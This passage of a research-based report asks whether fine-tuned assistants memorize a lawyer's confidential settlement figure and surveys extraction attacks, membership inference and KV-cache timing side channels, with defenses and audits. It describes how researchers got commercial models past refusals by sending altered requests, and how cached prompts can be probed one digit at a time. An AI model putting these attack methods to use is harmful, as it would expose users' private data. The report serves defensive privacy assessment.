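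| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 | No | Also 4 copies each | 3.4 | 970 of 10,000 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 | No | Some with many more copies | 13.3 | 1 of 10,000 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64 | Yes | Also 64 copies each | Below 1.2 | Beyond 4,300 of 10,000 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1 | No | Up to 4 copies each | 4.1 | 1,160 of 20,000 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1 | No | Some with 8 or 16 copies | 7.0 | 160 of 20,000 |

The last two rows are the most direct evidence against the idea that a unique text leaves no usable trace. A single copy moved the typical code from around the middle of the list to the top 6 percent, or to the top 1 percent when other codes appeared more often. The model had learned something about the code, though not enough for an attacker to identify it from its rank. With two copies and no heavily repeated codes, the typical code ranked about 20th of 20,000.

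The biggest factor was whether the user's message contained the code during training. When it did, the model showed no sign of memorization even after 64 copies, because it had learned to repeat whatever code the message contained. When the researchers substituted a new code, the model repeated that one instead. In the email task, after 64 copies of each code, models trained without the codes in the user's message recited all 64, and models trained with them there recited none.

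This helps a lawyer who asks only for a shorter version of the memo. The settlement figure is in the lawyer's message, and the assistant copies it into the summary. If the provider fine-tunes only on the reply, the model will probably learn to copy figures from memos rather than memorize this one.

The risk is higher if the assistant works out the ceiling itself, for example by adding up the likely damages and the cost of a trial, because the reply then contains a number the lawyer never typed. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested something similar by writing the message's code in binary or as a series of fruit names, so the model had to convert it. Exposure generally fell between the results for visible and hidden codes. If the provider also trains the model to predict the lawyer's side of the conversation, the model has to predict the figure where it first appears in the memo, which is much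 more like the hidden-code experiment.

Memorization of a code also depended on the other data in the training set. GPT-OSS-20B barely memorized a code with four copies when every other code also had four, but four copies were enough to reach the maximum exposure when some codes appeared many more times. A lawyer can't know what else is in the provider's dataset, so no number of copies is safe in general. In one run with a different Qwen model, adding 512 other codes that each appeared only once did not increase memorization. This suggests that the repeated codes cause the effect, though one run is weak evidence.

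Wei and colleagues found very little interference of this kind. But they compared the effects of unrelated types of text, such as biographies and test questions, which made up less than 0.1% of the pretraining data. The codes in the OpenAI experiments all had the same format and made up a much larger share of a small dataset. A provider that fine-tunes on many similar legal requests would fall between these two cases.

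The effect of placing a secret late in training can depend on how large the weight adjustments are at that point. Moving eight copies from early to late in fine-tuning raised the median exposure in GPT-OSS-20B from 3.7 to 13.3 when the size of each adjustment was held constant. When the adjustments shrank toward the end, as they do in many training runs, late copies had an exposure of only 1.3.

### Why counting copies is not enough

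*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) used real documents instead of invented codes. The researchers fine-tuned seven models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights to write follow-up plans from about 26,000 German hospital discharge summaries. The summaries contained people's names, but the plans the models had to produce did not. The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether it produced that name.

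Before fine-tuning, the models got between 1 and 51 names right. Afterwards, they got between 1 and 40, with the largest model falling from 51 to 40. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of memorization when the secret is easy to guess, a problem that counterfactual memorization is meant to solve. The same doubt would apply to a round settlement ceiling like $5,000,000, but not to one like $4,137,000.

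Fine-tuning had a clearer effect when the researchers also supplied the first letter of the name. The smallest Llama model's correct answers rose from 25 to 91, although it still produced only 15 different names. In that model, a name's frequency in the training data explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often the researchers extracted it. They suspect that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the task matter more. Names in document headers, for example, appeared very often but were hard to extract.

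This is consistent with the evidence that more copies of a secret increase memorization, but it means a lawyer can't calculate the risk from the number of copies alone. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that their results show trends, not the probability of extracting a natural document, and that other questions might recover codes that theirs missed. All of these models are smaller than the leading commercial ones.

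### Storage, extraction and attribution

A court hearing expert evidence about memorization may fail to distinguish whether a secret is in the model's weights, whether a stranger can extract it, and whether the stranger can connect it to its owner.

If a model reproduces a long passage of its training data verbatim, that is strong evidence that the text is stored in its weights, because the chance of this happening by accident is extremely small. Nicholas Carlini, the first author of *The Secret Sharer*, gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that produced exact passages from its training data without meaningful input. AIhub's *Rethinking LLM memorization* (2024) proposes a related test: a training text must be stored in the weights if a prompt with fewer tokens than the text can make the model reproduce it.

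Neither test suits a settlement figure, which is only a few tokens long. Any question that identifies the client is longer than the answer, so the model would fail the length test even if it had memorized the figure perfectly. Exposure is a better measure, and it shows that storage is a matter of degree. If training moves the true figure from rank 5,000 to rank 600, the weights contain some information about it, but an opponent would struggle to use it.

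A stranger's chance of extracting the secret depends on how much they know and how hard they try. Mahari's conclusion is about ordinary use of an assistant, which may be the right standard for an accidental leak to another customer. But an opponent with millions of dollars at stake could write prompts from the court filings and repeat them thousands of times, or use the specialized attacks that researchers have tried on commercial models.

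Linking a secret to the right client is a separate difficulty, though a small one if the memo names the client. Wei and colleagues tested a harder case. They inserted chats under invented usernames and asked a model to match each user's personality to one of ten names. The model was right at most 34 percent of the time, after 64 copies, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When given the username and asked for the personality, it did little better than chance. Indirect clues were therefore much less useful than a biography that stated a person's name and details together.

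The City Bar's report combines all three issues when it says that known attacks have not extracted a unique privileged prompt and traced it to the user through ordinary interaction. That can be true even if the prompt is in the weights. It can also be true if a determined opponent could extract the figure without learning which account it came from, which the opponent doesn't need to know.

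## Testing a trained model with extraction attacks

An extraction attack queries a model on purpose to recover text from its training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann reserve "extraction" for deliberate attempts. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* quotes them as using "regurgitation" for near-exact copies that a model produces regardless of what the user intended.

### How an extraction attack works

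An attacker begins with some knowledge of the target. An opposing lawyer, for example, knows the basic facts of the lawsuit and can guess how a memo about settlement might begin. The attacker uses this knowledge to write prompts and collects many answers from the model. Most of the answers will be made up, so the attacker ranks them by how likely they are to come from the training data. A researcher testing the model then checks the top answers against the training data. A real attacker normally can't do that, so a published success rate may include correct answers that a real attacker would not have recognized as correct.

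An untargeted attack succeeds if it extracts any training text, while a targeted attack must extract one chosen secret. An untargeted attack can therefore succeed by getting the model to recite a psalm, which does not help an attacker learn a secret such as the most a client would pay to settle a lawsuit.

Attacks also differ in the access they need. An ordinary ChatGPT user sees only answers. Some programming interfaces also return the probability of each token, which would let an attacker compare the probabilities of all 10,000 possible figures instead of waiting for the model to output one. Someone who has the weights can calculate anything the model computes and also retrain it. Customers can do some retraining without the weights if the provider lets them fine-tune a hosted model.

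*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) traces the usual method to 2021, when Carlini and others had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text, ranked it, and found passages of training data that included sensitive information. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extended these untargeted attacks to ChatGPT. Its training as a chatbot had made it poor at simply continuing a text, but a repetitive task could disrupt that training and make it output memorized passages.

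### Books from commercial assistants

Later attacks recovered far longer texts from commercial models. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four models in August and September 2025, with access only to the models' answers. They gave each model the opening of a book, typically a sentence or two, and asked it to continue. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book.

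Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Altered requests before the model complied | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
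| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These results come from single runs with different settings for each model, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Harry Potter was also unusually easy to extract. The researchers tried 11 books still under copyright, and most of those experiments recovered 10 percent or less of the book.

The researchers could not inspect the training data, so they counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. This check cannot detect something as short as a settlement figure. The experiment shows that someone with an ordinary account can get past a commercial model's safeguards and recover memorized text. It does not show that a model would have memorized a private memo, because a memo, unlike a famous novel, does not appear in many copies.

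### Attacks that change the model

Attackers with more access to a model can mount stronger attacks. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, noticed that when a repetitive task made a model output memorized text, the model had first been highly uncertain about the next token for a stretch. They used the model's weights to search for inputs that would produce this uncertainty. These inputs look like nonsense to a reader.

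The researchers tried 500 prompts on each model and counted an output if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched public collections of training text. The attack succeeded on 22.2 percent of prompts with Llama 2, a 70-billion-weight model that Meta published, compared with 0.2 percent for the older repetition attack. Llama 3-Instruct, which Meta had trained to behave as an assistant, was harder to attack. The researchers first weakened that training by fine-tuning the model on questions paired with wrong answers, then recovered exact matches on 6.0 percent of prompts. Allowing up to 10 wrong tokens out of 50 raises the rate to 18.8 percent. That allowance makes sense for prose, but one wrong digit can change a settlement ceiling from $4 million to $9 million.

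The attack was untargeted, so it would not help an opponent find a specific memo. Fine-tuning can also help an attacker who wants particular information. Authors Alliance describes a study called *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, in which researchers fine-tuned three models on the novels of Haruki Murakami. The models then reproduced substantial text from more than 30 other authors, in some cases over 80 percent of a book. The fine-tuning data did not include those books, so the models must have memorized the text earlier.

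*Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning could recover private information that a model no longer gave when asked. The six models tested had up to about 4 billion weights and had learned the email addresses of named people from the Enron collection. Further training on unrelated text made the models worse at recalling 100 of these addresses. The researchers then had each model guess addresses and fine-tuned it on the 50 guesses to which it gave the highest probability, without supplying any real addresses.

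GPT-2 Medium improved the most, from 42 correct addresses to 63. The other models gained between 6 and 17 points. To check that the fine-tuning had not just made the model better at guessing, the researchers applied the same changes to a version that had never seen the 100 addresses. It got 13 right both before and after. It could guess some correctly because the researchers had derived each person's name from the address, which made the name a strong clue.

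A settlement figure offers no such clue. Li and colleagues also tried addresses made of random characters, which are more like the figure in the memo. One model recalled 95 percent of them before the unrelated training and 1 percent afterward, and the attack never raised this above 2 percent. This is good news for the client, particularly if the provider continues to train the model on other material. However, the researchers counted only complete, correct answers, so they would have missed partial memorization.

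### Attacks in different words or languages

The opposing lawyer has not read the memo and would have to guess its wording. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, measured how much the exact wording matters. They collected English web passages containing Twitter handles, email addresses or phone numbers, and gave seven published models the 200 tokens before each handle, address or number. They then repeated the attack with translations and paraphrases of that text.

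Phone numbers are the best comparison for the memo, because a handle or email address often resembles its owner's name. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights produced 388 of 3,000 phone numbers correctly when given the original English, and 111 when given a French translation. GPT-J, which was trained mainly on English, fell from 495 to 18. The researchers searched the web for a sample of their translations and found no matches, so the translated text was probably not in the models' training data.

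Rewording the English reduced the number of correct handles and email addresses to between a quarter and a third of the original, and rewording and translating together reduced it to about a tenth. An opponent working from court filings can therefore extract much less than a researcher who has the exact text. But a provider that tests its model only in English could miss leaks in other languages, for instance if a filter recognizes only English requests.

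### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest method is to check the probability the model assigns to the text, since training on a text raises its probability. An attacker can use the same method to choose between candidate answers.

Al Sahili and colleagues tested how much the more elaborate ranking methods improve extraction. They took 1,000 passages that each occurred once in the training data of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, generated 20 candidates for the next 50, and ranked the candidates with 11 methods. Choosing the most probable candidate was right 50.8 percent of the time, and the best of the other methods reached 51.0 percent. The benchmark uses passages chosen because they were fairly easy to extract, so a success rate of about half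 is not typical for text that appears once.

The methods differed more when the researchers used them to decide whether the top candidate was genuine. The best one compared the candidate's probability after the true opening with its probability on its own. When set to accept 5 percent of wrong candidates, it accepted 40.9 percent of the right ones, compared with 37.2 percent for plain probability.

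In an experiment that should worry the client more, they fine-tuned two small models on Enron emails, 2,000 of which contained phone numbers they would try to recover. They then gave each model the text before each number. When an email appeared once in the training set, Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) gave the right number 33.5 percent of the time and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion weights) 44.8 percent. When it appeared five times, the rates were 73.6 and 94.4 percent.

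These rates are much higher than the results with random four-digit codes would suggest for a single copy. One reason may be that some of the phone numbers also appeared in the pretraining data, since the Enron emails have been public for years, or in other emails, since people repeat their numbers in signatures. The reported rates do not exclude such numbers. The researchers also knew the exact text before each number. Even so, the result adds to the evidence that a fine-tuned model can retain text from a single copy.

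The attacker could also often tell a right number from a wrong one. When the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect answer at random, the model assigned the correct one a higher probability about 91 percent of the time. In the pretraining experiments by Kandpal and colleagues, attempts to recognize text that appeared only once in the training data did little better than guessing. An attacker who can see token probabilities may therefore find a fine-tuned model easier to attack.

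A client might also want to use membership inference to prove that a provider trained on the memo, but this is difficult. Al Sahili and colleagues describe some benchmarks on which the methods do little better than guessing, and others on which they seem to do very well. In some of the benchmarks with good results, the texts inside and outside the training data came from different periods, so a program that only counted words could tell them apart without using the model. An expert witness who claims to have detected the memo should show that the same method does not also flag similar memos the provider never had.

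### Conversations recovered from task bots

None of these experiments used conversations between people and an assistant. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer by studying task bots, which are chatbots built for a narrow job, such as booking restaurants and trains. After each user message, the bot writes a dialogue state, a structured summary of what the user has asked for so far, such as an expensive Chinese restaurant in the north of town. It uses the state to search a database and then replies.

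The researchers built a task bot by fine-tuning a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on MultiWOZ, a public collection of 8,438 such dialogues. During training, the model learned to predict the states, the bot's actions and its replies, but not the user's messages. The researchers concluded from this, without testing it, that nobody could extract the users' own words, so they attacked the states instead.

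The attacker could see the probability of each token but not the weights. In the untargeted attack, the attacker gave the model only the label that introduces a state and let it write the rest. In 10,000 attempts with ordinary random sampling, the model produced 336 different states that matched the training data and about six times as many that did not.

Ranking improved these odds. It was difficult because the model gave high probabilities to common details, such as a popular restaurant, whether or not they belonged together. The researchers' new method, which resembles the best one in Al Sahili and colleagues' study, compares how probable the details are after the attacker's text with how probable they are alone.

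In the targeted attack, the attacker already knew part of a real state and wanted the rest. For example, an attacker might know which hotel a person booked and want to know which train that person took. The table shows the best results among the 100 highest-ranked answers.

| Attack | Complete states that matched the training data | Individual details that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, existing ranking methods | 26% | 68% |
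| Untargeted, new ranking method | 42% | 76% |
| Targeted, new ranking method | Over 70% | 100% |

The attack became less accurate as the number of details of the state the attacker already knew rose to about six, then became more accurate as it rose further. The researchers attribute this partly to repetition in the training set, which contained a separate example for each turn of a dialogue. Each example included everything the user had asked for up to then, so early requests appeared more often than late ones.

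The other reason is that people who begin with the same requests later make different ones. Given the start of a real state, the model ranked the true next detail first only 20 to 30 percent of the time, although that detail was often in the top five.

The percentages in the table measure matches with the training data, not a user's chance of being exposed. The researchers counted a state as extracted if it matched all or part of any state in the training data. A train on Friday for two people would count, even though many users might have asked for one. An individual detail counted if it appeared anywhere in the training data, so the 100 percent result does not mean that the attack connected each detail to the right person. The researchers also took the known details for the targeted attack from the training data, and they did not compare the bot with one that had never trained on these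 dialogues. Some of the matches may therefore come from general patterns in how people book restaurants.

A comparable attack on the settlement memo would succeed if the model, given the client's name and the facts of the accident, produced that client's ceiling. The study does not show this, but it does show that fine-tuning on conversations can leave traces of what users wanted, even if the model never learns to predict their messages.

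When a general assistant summarizes a memo, it restates what the lawyer supplied, much as the task bot's dialogue state restates what its user supplied. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments, models trained on such replies learned to copy from the input instead of memorizing. Zhang and colleagues propose encouraging this copying by randomly replacing the details in training dialogues.

The bot also differs greatly from an assistant. It handled only seven subjects and 24 types of detail, so an attacker could list every type and force the model to fill them in. An assistant's conversations have no fixed form, so it is harder for an attacker to know what to ask for. Those conversations can also contain much more damaging material than a dinner reservation.

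### A test for the settlement memo

In a better test, the tester would plant decoys (invented secrets) in the training data. The tester could write 200 conversations in which a lawyer asks for help with a settlement memo. Each would have a fictional client, a fictional dispute, and a settlement ceiling drawn at random from the 10,000 possible figures.

The tester would train one model on these conversations along with other data, and a second on the same data without the decoys, following the provider's usual process as closely as possible. The tester would then query both models about each fictional client a fixed number of times, chosen in advance, perhaps 1,000 per client. The figure a model gives most often would count as the attacker's only guess.

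If a model has learned nothing about the decoys, each guess has one chance in 10,000 of being right. The expected number of correct guesses for 200 clients is 0.02, and the chance of two or more is about one in 5,000. Even two correct answers would therefore be strong evidence of memorization, unless the second model also got them right, in which case the queries probably contained enough information to infer the figures.

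The tester should run the attack assuming different amounts of attacker knowledge. One version should use only what an opponent could learn from court filings, with prompts in several wordings and languages. Another should supply the whole memo up to the figure, as a worst case. If token probabilities are available, the tester should also calculate each decoy's exposure to catch partial memorization.

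The tester also needs to check that the attack works. They could train a third model on many copies of each decoy, which the attack should recover. This should be a separate model because, in the experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues, heavily repeated codes made a model more likely to memorize the other codes.

A provider could run this test, and so could a law firm that fine-tunes its own model. An ordinary customer can't, because they wouldn't know whether the provider had selected their conversations for training. A lawyer could paste decoys into a consumer account and question the provider's next model about them, but if the attack failed, the decoys might never have been used in training.

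### What a failed attack proves

Suppose the attack recovers none of the 200 decoys. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be

(1 − p)^200.

This is 5 percent when p is about 1.5 percent, so the result is compatible with a model that would reveal about one memo in 67. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 decoys. Putting so many similar memos into one training set could change what the model memorizes, so spreading them over several training runs would be better.

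The calculation also applies only to the attack the tester used. Ko and colleagues tried the older repetition attack on Llama 3-Instruct with 500 prompts, and it never succeeded. By the same arithmetic, a tester could have concluded that the success rate was below 0.6 percent. But the researchers' own attack, which required changing the model, succeeded on 6.0 percent of prompts.

A refusal is even weaker evidence that the model has not memorized a text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused requests for Harry Potter hundreds of times before it produced nearly the whole book. A tester who stopped after 200 attempts would have tested only the safeguards, not whether the model had memorized the book.

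If an attack recovers the heavily repeated decoys but fails to extract the client's information, the client has reason to think that an opponent with the same access, knowledge and number of queries would probably fail too. This may be enough if the opponent has only an ordinary account, but not if the provider publishes the weights, because anyone could keep them and try better attacks as researchers invent them. The result also applies only to the tested model, so someone has to repeat the test if the provider keeps the conversation and trains another model on it.

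## Checking for leaks between customers on shared servers

A provider that never trains on the settlement memo still has to process it, often on a machine that is serving other customers at the same time, possibly including the opposing lawyer. Most research on leaks between customers who share a server concerns the KV cache, where the server stores intermediate results for reuse.

### Why a fast reply can reveal a match

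For every token it reads, a language model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values. The keys determine which earlier tokens matter to the current one, and the values carry the information those tokens contribute. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two requests that open with the same words have identical keys and values up to the first token that differs. If one user asks "How do I install Windows?" and another asks "How do I install Linux?", the server can reuse its results for everything before the last word.

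The server needs a quick way to find stored results. vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, divides text into blocks, by default of 16 tokens, and computes a hash for each. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, describes how the program chains the hashes together:

h₀ = H(block 0), and hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, block j).

Each block's hash includes the previous one, so a match on the third block means the first two also match. Changing the first word of a request changes every hash, so the server has nothing to reuse. SGLang, a similar program, stores text in a tree and can match it one token at a time.

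Addagada sent a model 2,119 tokens of text and measured the time to the first token of the reply. It was 149.6 milliseconds when the text was new and 32.8 milliseconds when the server had stored results for it. If customers share a cache, someone who sends a text for the first time and gets an unusually fast reply can infer that another customer sent it recently.

### Guessing the settlement figure

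Suppose the memo gives the ceiling as $4,137,000, and the opposing lawyer knows every word before the figure. The lawyer could send that text followed by each possible figure in turn and look for a fast reply, which would take up to 10,000 requests.

If the server matches one token at a time and each digit is a token, the opposing lawyer can guess the digits one by one. The lawyer first tries the ten possible opening digits. The request ending in 4 matches one more token than the others, so its reply comes slightly sooner. The lawyer keeps the 4 and tries ten values for the next digit. Finding four digits this way takes at most 40 requests instead of 10,000. Many models treat up to three digits as one token, which raises the maximum to 1,010 requests, ten for the millions and 1,000 for the thousands.

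Matching in blocks weakens the shortcut. If all four digits fall in the same 16-token block, a guess gets a faster reply only when the whole block is right. The opposing lawyer again needs 10,000 requests and also has to know the words that follow the figure, up to the end of the block. If a block boundary falls between the second and third digits, 200 requests are enough. Blocks don't protect a figure the lawyer already suspects, because, as Addagada points out, checking one value takes a single request whatever the block size.

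The unknown text before the figure is a bigger obstacle. A match has to start at the first token, so the opposing lawyer needs the exact text of the provider's hidden instructions, the request from the client's lawyer and the memo up to the ceiling, in order. If even one comma is wrong, nothing after it can match. The danger is much greater if a legal product puts the ceiling into a standard form, since anyone with an account can learn the form's wording.

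Stored results also expire. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists lifetimes of 5 minutes for Anthropic, 5 to 10 minutes for OpenAI, an hour by default for Google's Gemini, and hours to days for DeepSeek. The server also caches each guess, so if the opposing lawyer repeats one to be sure, the second reply may be fast only because of the first attempt. Flooding the server with other text would clear the guess from the cache, but it would clear the memo too.

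### Attacks on researchers' own servers

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, recovered other users' prompts from a server they had set up with SGLang, one chip and a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. SGLang first serves the waiting request that has the longest match with text already in its cache, so they used the order of the replies rather than their timing. They sent a batch of guesses at the next token, suggested by another language model, with identical dummy requests before and after the batch. The reply to a correct guess came back before those to the second group of dummies, while replies to wrong guesses came back after them.

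An attacker who knew the form recovered the user's entries completely in 170 of 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts, with an average of 132 guesses per token. In one case, the attacker learned a user's gender, age, weight and height in 60 guesses. An attacker who knew nothing in advance recovered only 56 of the prompts completely and failed altogether on 22.

The tests that counted guesses were easy for the attacker because there was only one other user, and the counts leave out the dummy requests. In a separate test, the attack recovered much less text once there were more than 200 users, who together sent less than one request a second. Their requests filled the chip's memory, so the server discarded the target prompt before the attacker had finished.

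In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) instead used reply times to attack a chatbot on their own local network, aiming to recover its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. They report 89.0 percent accuracy for individual tokens, not whole prompts, and about 111 requests per recovered token. The attack recovered an average of fewer than 12 tokens from each of the 100 prompts, out of 200, on which it did best. The attacker could also put the system prompt back into the cache at any time by sending the chatbot a message, but an attacker seeking the memo could not make the client's lawyer send it again.

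Their experiment on a commercial service is more worrying for a law firm. They built an application that summarized documents with DeepSeek's model and, as is common, sent all its users' files through one DeepSeek account. The attacker had copies of 200 long documents and tried to tell which ones another user had uploaded. The attack detected 89 percent of the uploaded documents and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others. An opponent who has handed over thousands of documents in a lawsuit could use it to learn which of them the firm's lawyers are studying, though it can't reveal a memo the opponent has never seen.

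### Audits of commercial services

The opposing lawyer can use these attacks only if the provider lets customers share a cache. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent about 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a text with the same first 95 percent from another account, and compared the reply times with those for new random text. Nobody else could have sent the same letters, so a consistently faster reply meant the accounts shared a cache.

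Seven of the 17 providers shared caches between unrelated customers. The seven included OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, which did so only for models that convert text into numbers for search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organization. At least five providers made changes after the researchers warned them.

Gu and colleagues could not turn this into a practical way to read someone's prompt, because one additional matching token changed the reply time too little to detect reliably. Detection also became harder as prompts fell below about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words), so a brief memo would be difficult to find even if the opposing lawyer knew most of it.

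Sharing within an organization can still matter to a law firm that has barred one of its lawyers from a case because of a conflict of interest. That lawyer could test whether colleagues had recently sent a particular text. Gu and colleagues suggest that a company with this concern open separate organizations for different groups of employees.

By late 2025, the remaining weakness was in companies that resell access to models. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, found no sharing between accounts when customers used OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks directly. Sharing reappeared at all three when he sent the same kind of requests through OpenRouter, which resells access to many providers' models. OpenRouter used its own account with each provider, so all its customers looked like one organization to the provider. Every cross-account request that should have matched did so with Groq, compared with 4.8 percent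 with OpenAI. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider accounts. According to a summary by Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI products, another study, *KeyPooling*, found the same kind of sharing in five setups where the researchers had deliberately pooled accounts.

Groq and OpenAI report how many of a request's tokens came from the cache, and OpenRouter passed that number on, so Fahey didn't need to time those providers' replies.

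A firm can run this test with two of its own accounts and random text, so no client's information is at risk. It should send the test requests through the same product its lawyers use, because testing the provider's own interface would miss a problem like OpenRouter's. The most expensive of Gu and colleagues' tests on chat models cost between $1.69 and $8.44. A negative result is good evidence for the day of the test, but the provider may change its settings later.

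### How other traffic hides the signal

Most of these measurements come from quiet servers or long texts. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, studied a vLLM server that real users were also using. Without extra load, the server replied faster to cached text than to uncached text in 79.0 percent of paired comparisons, where guessing would give 50 percent. This fell to 63.3 percent when two simulated clients began sending a steady stream of requests. Increasing the number of clients to eight did not detectably weaken the signal further.

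The drop also occurred on a pair of linked machines running vLLM, while two small tests with SGLang were inconclusive. The drop is a reason to doubt that an opponent could find the settlement ceiling one digit at a time on a busy commercial server.

A lawyer shouldn't treat traffic as a defense, and Abu Bakar does not claim it is one. If comparisons were independent and each was right 63.3 percent of the time, the majority of nine would be right about 80 percent of the time. An attacker can make nine comparisons for text that keeps returning to the cache, such as a system prompt, but not easily for a memo sent once. Attackers can also test when traffic is low. Traffic also doesn't hide a token count that the provider reports.

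### Separate caches, selective sharing and disguised delays

The surest defense is to give each customer a separate cache, which the server can do by mixing a different secret value for each customer into the first hash. Each later hash depends on the one before it, so they all change too, and one customer's request can't match another's stored text. This protects the memo without anyone having to recognize it as sensitive. But it works only if the server can identify each customer, which it couldn't do when OpenRouter's customers shared an account.

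Separate caches make the server repeat work on text that many customers send, such as a common set of instructions. Chu and colleagues found that this lengthened the wait for the first token by 2.3 to 8.9 percent on a model with 13 billion weights and by 8.3 to 38.9 percent on one with 70 billion. Addagada proposes adding the secret value only where the private text begins, so that customers can still share the instructions before it. He estimates that this would keep about 93 percent of the time saved in a typical case, but he has not built it.

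Chu and colleagues' own system, SafeKV, treats all new text as private, checks it in the background for sensitive content, and lets other customers reuse whatever passes. It makes text private again if it detects a suspicious pattern of reuse. SafeKV handles up to 2.66 times as many requests as separate caches. However, its protection depends on recognizing a secret. Its rules look for things like identity numbers and bank accounts, so a sentence saying that a company would pay $4,137,000 might pass as ordinary business text.

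In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) claim a provable defense that lets customers keep sharing the cache. Mirage counts how many different continuations a customer tries after the same sensitive opening. With the default settings, the first continuation gets a normal reply, but a second soon afterwards triggers a lockdown. During a lockdown, the server still uses the cache but delays the whole reply long enough to make it look uncached.

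The table shows results from Yan and Zhang's own tests. The attack results are for attempts to identify the first token of a private name from 467 candidates on a model with 14 billion weights. The waiting times are for 64 customers sharing one sensitive opening on a nearly full server running a model with 8 billion weights.

| Defense | Attack success | Wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 542 ms |
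| Separate caches | 0.5% | 1,858 ms |
| SafeKV | 0.5% | 1,777 ms |
| Mirage | 0.2% | 611 ms |

The proof sets a minimum number of requests that an attacker needs. For an attacker who must be almost certain of the answer, it is approximately

k ≥ N + (H − N)/δ,

where N is the number of guesses allowed before the lockdown, H is the attacker's uncertainty in bits, and δ is the most that one delayed reply can reveal, also in bits. The settlement ceiling has 10,000 possible values, so H is 13.3. Yan and Zhang allow one free guess and measured δ at about 0.06, which gives a minimum of about 206 requests. A real attack would probably need many more, but the proof does not rule out one that succeeds after 206. The theorem is much more reassuring for a long secret than for a four-digit one.

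It also depends on three assumptions. Mirage must recognize the opening as sensitive and count every guess against it. The gaps between later tokens must reveal nothing that the first delay did not. And delayed replies must differ from truly uncached ones by no more than δ, which Yan and Zhang measured with particular statistical tests, so a better test could find a larger difference. One of their own tests scored 0.63 on the largest model, where 0.5 is chance. The conversion they used to get a δ of 0.06 would turn that score into a δ of 0.26 and reduce the minimum to about 48 requests, although random variation inflates scores of this kind.

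A patient attacker might also wait for each lockdown to end. In an idealized test where the count reset before every guess and the victim's text never left the cache, the attack succeeded 76.5 percent of the time. Yan and Zhang reply that a real server would discard the text during the wait. That is a good answer if the cache keeps text for five minutes, but a weaker one if it keeps text for a day.

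Separate caches are the better choice for a confidential memo, because hardly anyone else will send the same memo and sharing its stored results saves the provider almost nothing.

None of this automatically covers a semantic cache, which stores finished answers and returns them to anyone who asks a similar enough question. An attacker doesn't need the exact wording of another user's question. Song and colleagues tested whether another user had asked about a particular person with a particular medical condition, and detected 81.4 percent of such requests with a single question. Changing the hashes doesn't help, because the cache matches questions with similar meanings. A provider has to store each customer's answers separately or use the version of Mirage that Yan and Zhang adapted for semantic caches.

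### What encrypted traffic gives away

An attacker who can watch the lawyer's internet connection, such as the operator of an office or hotel network, doesn't need an account with the provider. Encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of the packets that carry them, and assistants usually send a reply piece by piece as the model produces it.

In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used packet sizes to work out the length of each token in a reply, then had a language model guess the words. They reconstructed 29 percent of replies accurately and inferred the topic of 55 percent. Gu and colleagues mention two later attacks that used the delays between packets. These work because some servers produce several easy-to-predict tokens at once, so the timing of the packets depends on the content of the reply.

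Providers can hide token lengths by padding packets or by sending several tokens together. *Whisper Leak*, a 2025 study by researchers at Microsoft, showed that topics could still leak. The researchers trained programs to recognize conversations about a chosen subject, such as money laundering, from packet sizes and timing. On the 28 models tested, the programs could often separate the chosen subject from others almost perfectly. OpenAI and Microsoft, among others, responded by adding text of random length to their replies. Padding and the other defenses the researchers tried reduced the leak but did not eliminate it.

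The settlement figure is fairly safe from this attack because $4,137,000 and $9,482,000 have the same length, though an observer might be able to tell a six-figure amount from a seven-figure one. The topic is more exposed. If the two sides mediate in a building whose network the opponent controls, the client's lawyer should assume the opponent could learn that someone is asking an assistant about settlement.

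### Software faults

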